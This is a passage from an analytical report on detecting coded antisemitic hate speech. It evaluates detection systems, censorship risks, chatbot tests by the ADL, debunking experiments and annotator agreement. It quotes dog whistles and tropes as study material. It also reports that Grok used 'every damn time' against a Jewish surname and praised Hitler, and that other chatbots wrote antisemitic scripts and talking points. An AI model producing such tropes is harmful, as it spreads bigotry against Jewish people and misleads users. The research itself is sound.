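On Twitter, one in ten of the keyword version's suggestions was correct, but it found only about 1.5 percent of the hidden terms, or two of roughly 140. The direct version found 60 percent of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were on the list, which works out to some 9,000 suggestions for about 85 correct terms. A moderator might find either result useful for some purposes, but neither provides an up-to-date list. The task would be harder in real conversation, because listed terms are rarer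 there than in this collection, where one tweet in seven contained one.

The language models were small, open Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Current models would probably make fewer silly suggestions, but they might also reproduce the glossary from their training data. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that even the models they used may have this problem.

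### What counts as a find

Sasse and colleagues counted any Gab or Twitter post that contained a listed term as containing a dog whistle. The list includes *bankers*, *federal reserve*, *welfare*, *working class*, *public school* and *Google*, so a tweet about a bake sale at a public school would count. They justify this shortcut by calling dog whistles "fairly unique", though they also list the lack of human labels as a limitation. The justification is hard to accept for terms like these. When Kruk and colleagues had GPT-4 check word matches for Silent Signals, it kept only about one in six.

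Word matching affects the search as well as the score. If *bankers* is a known term, EarShot will look for neighbors of every post containing the word, including complaints about overdraft fees, whose neighbors will mostly be about overdraft fees too. If the system then suggests *working class*, the suggestion counts as correct even if every tweet it processed used the phrase in its ordinary sense. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish posts with known terms from random posts, but the classifiers flagged nothing, possibly because many of the posts with known terms were ordinary too.

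EarShot did worst on the terms that matter most in economic talk. Its best versions found *George Soros* and *Rothschilds* on Reddit but missed *Federal Reserve* and *New York elite*. The researchers attribute these misses to the varied contexts in which people use the terms. The same versions also missed recent terms such as *jogger*. On Gab, the keyword version mostly returned open slurs, probably because its hate speech filter kept only the most blatant posts. The much cruder Word2Vec found subtler terms there, such as *chosenites*, a mocking name for Jews.

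The scoring also counts any term missing from the glossary as an error, even if it is a real discovery. When the researchers read the output by hand, they found some terms that they considered new dog whistles. One was *zogbots*, from "Zionist Occupied Government", for people who supposedly do what Jews tell them. This find is convincing because the word has no ordinary meaning and contains the conspiracy theory's acronym.

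Sasse and colleagues also proposed *oligarchy* as a code word. Their evidence is a Gab post that accuses a "DeepState-Oligarchy" of dividing the public and adds "We're all in this together!" They argue that *deep state* often implies a theory about Jewish influence, and that *oligarchy* can therefore carry the same hidden meaning. The post never mentions Jews, and the inference depends on two terms that are not usually about them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is Jewish, toured the United States in 2025 under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy". If a platform added the word to a watch list on this evidence, it would mainly be monitoring people who object to the political influence of the very rich.

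### A complaint about tariffs

In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues focused on antisemitic terms. They collected 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms, such as Telegram and GETTR, by searching for 16 expressions that included *Rothschild*, *Soros* and *New World Order*. Three people judged each post. About 72 percent of the posts were antisemitic, so even on these platforms, more than a quarter of the posts found with these search terms were not.

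Their opening example is a December 2022 post complaining that "Globalist" want "us" run by the elites and "don't lay tariffs on their friends". The researchers contrast it with a message from the hotel chain Hyatt, which flatters members of its loyalty club by calling them globalists. They think the post's antisemitic meaning is clear because it portrays globalists as separate from "us", in control of "our" fate and doing each other favors.

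The hotel's message is easy to tell apart from the post, but so is nearly any text that isn't about politics. Another angry post about trade would be a harder comparison. Supporters of free trade oppose tariffs on friendly countries, and opponents of free trade say that elites run things. Every part of the post makes sense as a complaint about trade policy, and assuming the target is Jewish doesn't explain anything that would otherwise seem odd. The writer may well have meant Jews, given where such posts circulate, but the wording doesn't show it.

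### A classifier that flags nearly everything

Kikkisetti and colleagues used their labeled posts to test whether knowing the code words helps a detector. They trained two versions of BERT, a small language model. The sentence-level version learned from whole posts. The term-based version located the listed code words in a post and learned from those words and the text around them. A combined method flagged a post if either version did.

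| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Term-based | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Combined | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The researchers describe a test set of 132 posts, 95 of them antisemitic. Flagging every post would give a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1.00, almost the same as the term-based version's scores. The paper's accuracy figures also fit this test set, and they imply that the term-based version caught about 92 of the 95 antisemitic posts and wrongly flagged about 34 of the other 37. The researchers had found all the posts by searching for suspicious terms, so the presence of such a term did little to distinguish the antisemitic posts from the rest.

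Combining the two versions should improve recall, because the term-based version could catch most of the roughly 16 antisemitic posts that the sentence-level version missed. But a rule that flags a post whenever either version does would keep all 34 of the term-based version's false positives, so its precision could be at most about 0.74. The reported precision of 0.92 implies only about 8 false positives, fewer than either version made alone, so the figures cannot all come from the same rule applied to the same predictions. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.92 is not good evidence that lists of code words make detectors more precise.

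### How ordinary words become suspects

The project mainly aimed to find new terms. Software extracted two- and three-word phrases that were frequent in the posts and distinctive of some of them. It then removed the original search terms and any phrase containing an obvious word such as "Jew", which left 94 candidates. BERT, after further training on 56,000 similar posts, measured how closely each candidate's context resembled those of 14 known antisemitic terms. A candidate counted as antisemitic if it scored above the median in at least nine of ten comparisons, each using a different amount of surrounding text.

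Of the 94 candidates, 29 were antisemitic by the researchers' own standard. The best version of the system found 24 of them and wrongly labeled about 14 others, including *New York City* and *big part*. That gives a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83. Because the method uses the median, it compares candidates only with each other. If a later batch contained no antisemitic phrases, half of them would still score above the median in each comparison.

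The standard itself is a larger problem. A phrase counted as a known antisemitic term if it appeared in a glossary of antisemitism or extremism, even inside the definition of another term. An earlier version of the paper, *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), reports that the researchers checked other phrases by searching Google for each one, with and without the word "antisemitism", and reading the first page of results. By these rules, *federal reserve* was a known antisemitic term and *central bank* a new one. A search for central banks and antisemitism returns pages about antisemitic theories of central banking. Those pages show that antisemites talk about central banks, but not that *central bank* is code for Jews.

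One post, which the system found through the phrase *interest groups*, says that interest groups control the US government, a standard complaint in American politics, and then accuses "the rootless cosmopolitan elite" of building safehouses. The antisemitism is in the second phrase, but the system counts *interest groups* as a find because the two appear together. Any method that judges words by the words around them, as EarShot also does, will make this mistake, because extremists discuss banks, taxes and elections like everyone else.

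A wrong entry can also lead to more wrong entries. Kikkisetti and colleagues plan to search for newly found terms in the next round and to supply them to hate speech detectors. If *central bank* were among the search terms, the next collection would include many posts about interest rates, and their vocabulary would be compared with a standard that now includes *central bank*. The researchers want a human team to check the terms first. The team could also check how people use a candidate outside extremist forums, which would rule out *central bank* but not *zogbots*.

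### Looking the word up

Newer work has models judge unfamiliar words without a fixed list. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeTox, a method that trains a small model to search the web when a sentence contains a term that may be new slang, and to read the results before deciding whether the sentence is toxic. SeTox covers Chinese slang, including insults and sexual and criminal slang. One example is *Android*, which some people use for anyone they consider poor or low-class, because the phones are cheaper than Apple's. The table shows how many of 490 toxic sentences each system caught.

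| System | Toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained without search | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no search | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with search (SeTox) | 93% |

Most of the small model's improvement came from training rather than search. But search helped more with terms the model didn't already know, raising the share caught from 85 to 94 percent. Without search, the model also gave wrong explanations for some correct verdicts. SeTox wrongly flagged only about 2 of 134 harmless sentences, but these sentences contained slang with a benign meaning, so they are a poor guide to how it would treat an ordinary ad for an Android phone.

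Web search lets a model learn a new term sooner, but somebody still has to explain the term online first. Cui and colleagues count a term as toxic only if the first page of search results shows a toxic meaning. This rule excludes private jokes and rare uses, but also any code that its users have kept secret. For a phrase like *international bankers*, the first page would show the antisemitic meaning whether or not a particular writer intended it.

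Models can sometimes recognize new code words from context alone, without a list or a search. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on posts containing simulated new slang for opioids. On average, the models caught 59 percent of the opioid posts with a precision of 0.98, and they beat both word lists in the comparison. Drug slang is easier to recognize than code about bankers, though, because it usually changes the topic of a post.

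### The same tools in a censor's hands

People also use coded language for reasons other than bigotry. Firoozfar and colleagues note that social media users disguise sensitive meanings to avoid surveillance as well as moderation, and Sasse and colleagues warn that their system, EarShot, could expose language that protects activists or marginalized groups. EarShot's search works the same way whatever terms it starts from, so someone could start with a few euphemisms for a banned protest, change the prompt to match, and use it to look for others.

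SeTox shows that a tool for finding coded hate could also be used for censorship. One of its five risk categories covers indirect references to politically or socially sensitive subjects. The published example is a nickname for Hitler, but a government could put its own critics in the same category. Cui and colleagues also report that the model recognized "calcium tablets" as code for "gay films", which sounds similar in Chinese, but judged the sentence safe. They count this as an error because distributing such films is illegal. Two of the researchers work at China's national computer network emergency response center, although the paper doesn't say that any censor uses the system.

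Chinese censorship already seems to use language models. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a model that flags content the government considers sensitive. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against corrupt police extorting entrepreneurs. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) adds that the data came with instructions for ranking content in 38 categories, and that its exact origin is unknown. When censors delete open complaints about money and officials, people have a reason to use code words instead.

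Researchers handle the risk differently. de Kock and colleagues, who worry about unjust profiling and preemptive prosecution, share their extremist forum data and models only with verified researchers who sign an agreement, while the code for FETCH! and SeTox is public. Restricting access protects the forum data but does less to keep others from using the method, since anyone with a collection of posts and a language model can repeat EarShot's three steps. Sasse and colleagues recommend that people review the output before anyone acts on it. Human review can keep a platform from banning the word *oligarchy*, but it doesn't help when the reviewers work for the censor.

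## What do chatbots do when a user speaks in code?

A chatbot replies directly to the person who used the coded word, usually without anyone checking the reply first, whereas a moderator can overrule a detector's flag or remove a wrong word from a list of suspected codes. No published test seems to have compared how chatbots respond to coded and ordinary uses of the same phrase in conversation. The closest evidence concerns openly antisemitic claims. In a large test, six chatbots were best at rejecting such claims when asked for their opinion and worst when given a document to summarize. In a separate experiment, a chatbot that used facts to argue with people who believed such claims changed their minds more than a warning alone did.

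### Five replies to one question

A user who asks, "Why do international bankers run the Federal Reserve?" may be using "international bankers" to mean Jews, or may have read that private banks own part of the central bank. The replies in the table are invented.

| Reply | Example | If the user meant Jews | If the user meant banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the code | "Running a central bank takes financial expertise." | Leaves the theory unchallenged | Accepts a false premise |
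| Repeats the code | "A few old banking families have controlled it since 1913." | Confirms the theory | Teaches the theory to someone new |
| Refuses | "I can't help with that." | May look like a cover-up | Leaves the question unanswered |
| Lectures | "That is an antisemitic conspiracy theory." | Names the bigotry but not the facts | Accuses an innocent person |
| Answers the claim | "They don't. The president nominates its governors and the Senate confirms them. Commercial banks own stock in the 12 regional Reserve Banks, but this gives them little say over interest rates." | Contradicts the theory | Answers the question |

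Missing the code is like a detector's false negative, and lecturing an innocent user is like its false positive. Repeating the code is worse than either because it adds a new false statement to the conversation. Only the last reply suits both the innocent user and the one who means the code.

### The ADL's test of six chatbots

Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League held more than 25,000 chats with six models, 4,181 with each. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) sorts the prompts into 37 topics in three categories. The anti-Jewish prompts used old stereotypes, such as the claim that Jews control the media or the financial system. The anti-Zionist prompts concerned Israel and its supporters, and the extremist prompts ranged from white supremacy to environmentally motivated arson.

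The researchers presented this material in five ways:

- survey questions about whether the model agreed with a statement
- open-ended prompts, such as a request for the strongest evidence on both sides
- conversations with several turns
- documents to summarize
- images to interpret

Human and AI evaluators scored the replies from 0 to 100. Outside the survey questions, the highest scores went to replies that told the user the prompt was harmful and explained why, according to Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*. An ADL researcher told a conference audience that a bare refusal did not earn full credit, according to Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026). The table takes its overall scores from JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* and its model versions from Gizmodo's *The CEO of the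 ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*, which doesn't give a version for Grok.

| Model | Company | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 80 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 49 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

The models generally did better on the old stereotypes than on the other two categories. Claude, for example, scored 90 on anti-Jewish prompts and 62 on extremist ones.

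The form of the request also mattered a great deal. Grok had a perfect score on the survey questions about Jews but scored zero on 5 of the 15 combinations of category and format, including some of the document summaries. It rejected a claim about Jewish control of the banks when researchers asked whether it agreed, so it evidently was able to reject such claims, but it did not do so when the same kind of claim appeared in a document.

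Other models had similar trouble with writing tasks. One wrote a YouTube script in which a character blames "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse. DeepSeek refused to write talking points for Holocaust denial but wrote others stating that Jewish "financial networks" had played an underappreciated role in American finance. A historian could defend a version of that claim, since Jewish partners ran several important investment banks, including Kuhn Loeb, but it would be propaganda in a list of talking points for a theory about Jewish control.

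Most of the published examples name Jews or Zionists openly, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots handle the claims behind dog whistles than of how they handle the dog whistles. The results are also for models from 2025, and the ADL cautions that a new test could give different ones.

### Did the test measure wrongful accusation?

The ADL doesn't appear to have tested whether chatbots also flag harmless prompts, since its description of its method mentions none. A chatbot that answered every question about central banks with a well-explained warning about antisemitism could have scored close to 100. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to include ordinary questions about banks and count the warnings.

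Some of the prompts could also come from people with good reasons to ask. One template asked for the strongest evidence for and against a claim, "with both sides presented equally persuasively". A debate coach or a teacher preparing a lesson might write that. The scoring rewards a model for telling such a user that the prompt is harmful, which is fair for Holocaust denial but less so for a claim that people legitimately dispute.

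The disputed claims are mostly about Israel. One anti-Zionist prompt stated that Israel was an illegal creation by the United Nations. Others replaced "Jews" with "Zionists" in old conspiracy theories, as in the claim that Zionists helped plan the September 11 attacks. That replacement is a kind of code, so a good test should include it. The statement about the United Nations is a legal and political opinion, and a chatbot that debated it without calling it harmful would apparently have lost points.

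Other Jewish groups and some of the ADL's own staff have criticized its definitions, Digitpatrox reports. Fortune (2026) quotes Aryeh Tuchman, who used to run the ADL's Center on Extremism and now works at Nexus. Tuchman said the ADL's treatment of anti-Zionism comes from genuine concern for the safety of American Jews, but that many people would disagree with it. The ADL responded to such objections in its latest annual count of antisemitic incidents, saying it takes care not to confuse general criticism of Israel with antisemitism. It does count the vilification of Zionism as antisemitic.

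Some psychological research supports part of the ADL's approach. *Antisemitism, conspiracy beliefs, and anti-Israel attitudes* (2026) reports a study of 373 people in which antisemitism predicted later hostility to Israel, and conspiracy beliefs about Israel and Zionists linked the two. This gives good reason to test chatbots on the claim about September 11, but less reason to include the statement about the United Nations, which alleges no secret plot.

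### The same question in English and Persian

A chatbot may recognize a hostile phrase in one language and treat it as neutral in another. The ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) gives examples from English and Persian answers about antisemitism and the war with Iran. Researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions, ten times in each language. That makes 640 answers, but the ADL reports 800 and doesn't explain the difference.

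One question was whether recent American behavior toward Iran had been "Jewlike". The word translates a common Persian insult for people with supposedly Jewish vices. In English, Gemini usually called the term an antisemitic trope. In Persian, it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. In one Persian answer, it said that the word describes bad moral qualities, but it went on to discuss the politics without calling the word antisemitic.

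Another question was whether Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews". In its English answers, Grok said there was no credible evidence for this and that the phrase echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. In one Persian answer, it denied only that Trump was a puppet "in the strictest sense" and added that Israel's influence on his decisions was evident.

Not all the Persian answers were worse in this respect. Another of Grok's replies attributed Trump's policy partly to his closeness to the Israeli government and to pro-Israel lobbying groups. It distinguished these from Jews in general and pointed out that many Jews oppose Israel's prime minister. That was a reasonable answer to a bad question because it separated a debatable claim about a government's influence from a bigoted one about an ethnic group.

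The ADL's explanation is that models learn to identify and reject antisemitism in English because far more English text does so. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn many codes from published explanations. The Persian answers also had gaps unrelated to prejudice. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and some of Gemini's Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical.

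The direction of the difference seems clear, but weaknesses in the evidence leave its size unclear. The researchers translated the Persian answers with another Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. The ADL also published examples and general findings but no scores for how often each model rejected an antisemitic claim.

### Grok and the surname

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X, used a dog whistle itself. PolitiFact reported that a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found that the account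 appeared to have no connection with the woman in the screenshot.

"Every damn time" is literally a complaint about something that keeps happening, but antisemites post it next to Jewish surnames to suggest that a Jew is always behind the trouble. CBS News reports that when users asked Grok what the phrase meant, it described it as a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about left-wing activists with names like Steinberg, which it said were often Jewish. A politician would probably have denied the hidden meaning, but Grok explained it publicly, which left no plausible deniability. Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

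xAI apologized and blamed an update to a "code path upstream" of the bot that was active for 16 hours. The company said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The posts also followed a change to make Grok more "politically incorrect". Musk gave a different account on July 12, as Maginative (2025) reports. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model.

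Both accounts could be partly right. An update can take only hours to change what a model will write, but this one probably didn't teach Grok the meme. Grok must have learned what "every damn time" means from its training data, unless the posts it was answering supplied the meaning. A moderation tool would need the same knowledge to catch the phrase.

### Stereotypes that nobody requested

Models can also reproduce the ideas behind a dog whistle without using any coded words. In *From Myth to Model*, Gutman and Gilead (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo generate 126 typically Jewish names and 126 others, and write a 100-word life story for each. They removed the names and every reference to religion from the stories. Two language models and 378 people then rated the characters on dozens of traits, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*.

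In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), the characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less likable. In an example with two 52-year-old men, Zachary Oppenheimer became an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success, while Curtis Stewart brings history to life and supports the people around him.

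The researchers next asked for famous fictional characters who matched each profile. The profile based on Jewish names produced Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, and Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*. The other profile produced Charlie Brown and Bilbo Baggins (Jeffay, 2026, *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*). When the researchers asked three models which social groups people associate with the villains' traits, all three included Jews. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because the researchers had told the models that the study was about prejudice, and an unbiased model that could identify the stereotype would give the same answer.

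The ratings are better evidence, but they have more than one possible explanation. The researchers removed names and religion but kept occupations, and readers may find any financial analyst more competent and less likable than a history teacher. The bias could therefore lie mainly in which jobs the model assigned. That would still matter to a novelist who asks a chatbot for minor characters and keeps getting Jewish financiers. The researchers repeated the findings on versions of DeepSeek and Mistral, but GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and how far the findings apply to current chatbots is unknown.

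### Arguing with believers

The best evidence on replying to antisemitic claims comes from a January 2025 experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They had 2,432 American adults rate six antisemitic conspiracy theories from 0 to 100, and about half rated at least one above 50. The most popular was that powerful Jewish families "like The Rothschilds or the Soros family" manipulate world events for their own benefit. The ADL supported the study, according to its *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025).

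The 1,224 people who believed at least one theory then described the one they had rated highest and gave their evidence for it. A model summarized what they wrote, and they rated their confidence in the summary. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

- One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to talk them out of it.
- Another discussed the pros and cons of working from home with Claude.
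- The last had the same conversation about working from home and then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

Afterward, everyone again rated their belief and their opinion of Jews. The table shows the effect of the argument compared with each other group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Measure | Compared with the unrelated chat | Compared with the warning |
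|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Favorability toward Jews, everyone | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Favorability toward Jews, people who started below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 |

The 13.1-point drop is 16 percent of the starting level and about 0.64 standard deviations, which is large for a single conversation. Earlier experiments on theories about subjects such as the Kennedy assassination found similar drops of 12 and 17 points. The changes in the middle row are too small to distinguish from zero. Favorability rose clearly only among the 266 people who had started with an unfavorable view of Jews.

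The warning by itself lowered belief by about 4 points, less than a third as much as the argument. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between lecturing users and answering them. It is unclear how accusatory the warning was, because Rabb and colleagues write in one place that it called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory and in another that it also called the belief antisemitic.

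About five weeks later, 896 of the participants returned. Average belief among people who had argued with Claude was 82 before the conversation, 67 right after it and 70 at the follow-up. Belief in the comparison group had also fallen by then, as often happens when researchers select people for unusually high answers. After allowing for this, Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect on belief remained. They estimate that a similar share of the effect on opinions of Jews lasted, but a simpler comparison of the groups found no significant difference in those opinions at the follow-up.

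The argument worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall. All the participants had also agreed to take part in a survey, but committed antisemites may refuse to talk to such a chatbot or decide that it is part of the conspiracy. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

### Does answering the claim avoid judging the speaker?

Claude did not have to work out what the participants meant. Four of the six statements mentioned Jews explicitly, the other two were about the Holocaust and Israeli operatives, and Claude's instructions stated which one each participant believed. A chatbot asked about international bankers does not have this information.

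A chatbot often doesn't need to know whether a user is speaking in code. The correct answer to who runs the Federal Reserve is the same for a neo-Nazi and for a student misled by a textbook. A chatbot that explains how presidents nominate the governors corrects both without accusing either. Someone who was hinting at Jews can still claim to have meant only bankers, but that denial no longer matters much because the reply also addresses the claim about bankers.

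The method can go wrong when the ordinary meaning of a remark is true. In the experiment, Claude was instructed to make the strongest case it could against the participant's belief. If a developer gave a chatbot the same instructions for any message that resembled a conspiracy theory, the chatbot might argue with someone who said that bankers had secretly rigged interest rates, as traders did with Libor. An honest reply has to concede whatever is true. In the Federal Reserve example, it has to concede that commercial banks own stock in the regional Reserve Banks.

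The chatbot must also decide whether to mention antisemitism. If it never does, a user who picked up *international bankers* from a video may keep repeating the phrase without knowing how others will hear it. A reasonable solution is to describe the phrase without commenting on the user's motives, for example by adding one sentence saying that some people use it as code for Jews. Even one sentence becomes a lecture if it appears in every reply about banks, so it makes most sense when the user claims that a hidden group is at work.

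Requests for writing are harder, and the models in the ADL's test did worst on them. Someone who asks for a speech against "the globalist bankers who own Congress" has made a claim but doesn't want to discuss it. The chatbot could write an angry speech that names actual banks, donations and votes, and explain to the user why it left out *globalist*. It could do this without deciding whether the user is a bigot. But it would be overruling the user's choice of word, and opponents of trade deals who use *globalist* in its ordinary sense could fairly object.

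Some coded remarks, such as "Every damn time" under a Jewish name or the greeting "Did you see Kyle?", make no claim that a chatbot could answer. But a chatbot can ask the user what the remark means, which a moderator with an anonymous post usually can't do. An innocent user can explain in a sentence, while someone using the code has to state the hostile meaning, invent an ordinary one or change the subject. The chatbot can then respond to what the user says.

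## Do different models and different people agree on what counts?

Researchers who test a detector usually have only the post and an annotator's label, and precision, recall and F1 scores treat that label as the right answer. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* (2021), Stanford researchers concluded that standard metrics "dramatically overstate" how well hate speech detectors perform, because people often disagree about the right answer. Models also disagree with one another, even about openly hostile sentences.

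Labels for coded speech are especially uncertain. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that they belong to the out-group for nearly every term in their glossary, and that the people who could confirm the hidden meanings have little reason to. People can also repeat a dog whistle without recognizing it, so two people could post the same sentence and mean different things. A test set would usually give both posts the same label.

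### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems that a website might use to screen posts. Three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google (the Perspective API). The other four were the general-purpose language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

The researchers generated 958,500 hostile sentences, 7,668 for each of 125 groups. Each sentence began with "All" or "Some", named a group and added a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores for two groups from six of the systems.

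| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Some of the variation comes from how each system uses the scale. OpenAI's service flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so OpenAI's would flag a text it scored 0.5 and Mistral's would allow one. But differences in scale can't explain why OpenAI's service gave the lowest score in the first column and the second highest in the other. It gave the same insults much higher scores when they were about Christians.

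The systems were less consistent about class than about race. Scores for insults to class groups averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.79 and 0.23 for racial groups. Definitions of hate speech usually cover race but often leave out class, so the systems may differ on whether insults based on class count. This matters for talk about welfare, where an insult to the poor may also be a coded insult to Black people.

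The systems also differed in how much weight they gave a single word. Claude scored positive sentences containing slurs against Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored it at about 0.02.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that sentences built from templates can't reproduce coded language. Systems might disagree even more about coded language, or they might agree more because they all miss it. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, says the two are extending the study to compare the systems' results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

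Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) argue in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that safety training alone doesn't fully explain why models disagree, and that the restrictions in place when a developer deploys a model matter more.

Newer models also differ from people, usually by flagging more. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labeled. It agreed with the people 86.4 percent of the time. It marked 748 texts as hateful that people had judged harmless, about 18 percent of the harmless ones, and missed 270 that people had judged hateful. The researchers then used GPT-5-mini to label a new test set, so a detector tested on that set would be marked wrong for allowing some texts that people would also allow.

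### Two readers with one definition

People who share a detailed definition can still disagree. In Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling's *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019), pairs of annotators who had studied antisemitism applied the IHRA definition, along with a written explanation of its stereotypes, to two random samples of tweets. Among 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a word beginning with it, one annotator marked 31 as antisemitic or probably antisemitic, and the other marked 21. In the "Israel" sample of 247 tweets, the counts were 31 and 23.

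The two annotators often disagreed because one had missed some context, and few of their disagreements were about what the definition meant. One of them flagged a tweet from MEMRI, an institute that tracks antisemitism in Middle Eastern media, without knowing what MEMRI does. In another case, only one of them seems to have read the article that a tweet linked to.

Annotators can also agree on a doubtful label. One tweet said that the film producer Harvey Weinstein, "who is Jewish and an active Democrat", had given his side of the story to a neo-fascist, and that people in "the ruling class" may despise the far right but still find it useful. Both annotators marked it as probably antisemitic because it can suggest that Jews belong to a scheming elite. The researchers point out that the tweet could also be harmless. It could be placing Weinstein in the ruling class because of his wealth and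 influence, and mentioning that he is Jewish to show how far such people will go to protect themselves. In a yes-or-no dataset, the annotators' agreement would make this tweet look like an easy case.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who flag few posts will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

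Suppose Anna and Ben each label 100 posts about bankers.

| | Ben: coded | Ben: ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: coded | 10 | 10 |
| Anna: ordinary | 10 | 70 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each marks 20 percent of the posts as coded. If they chose posts at random at that rate, both would say "coded" for 4 percent of posts (0.2 × 0.2) and "ordinary" for 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Researchers commonly call values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and those between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial".

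Annotators can agree on most tweets and still disagree about which ones are bigoted. Jikeli, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anti-Jewish Messages on Social Media*, had pairs of annotators label 11 samples of tweets. On one sample of tweets about Israel, the two agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. The paper's figures imply that one flagged about 17 tweets and the other 2, with none in common, so they agreed only on tweets that neither flagged.

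The researchers consider these ratings reliable because another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one label is rare, was 0.94. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that the annotators sorted most tweets the same way. It is much less useful to someone who wants to find antisemitic tweets, because the two annotators had not both labeled any tweet antisemitic before they discussed their answers.

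Across the 11 samples, the annotators disagreed about 315 tweets, and three rounds of discussion resolved all but two. Many of the disagreements arose because one annotator had overlooked something. But agreement after discussion can also mean that the more confident person prevailed, and a kappa calculated before the discussion can't show how often that happened.

### What raters believe

Ordinary raters' political views affect their judgments. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing. One read "I don't get government benefits just for being white", which implies that Black people get benefits for being Black. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, which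 measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with the racism ratings for the five anti-Black posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Rater's belief | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Hate speech does harm | +0.53 |

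People with more racist beliefs saw less racism in the posts. This is partly true almost by definition, because one of the five posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that statement will score high on the scale of racist beliefs and is unlikely to call it racist. The correlations also combine all five posts, so they don't show how opinions divided on the post about benefits.

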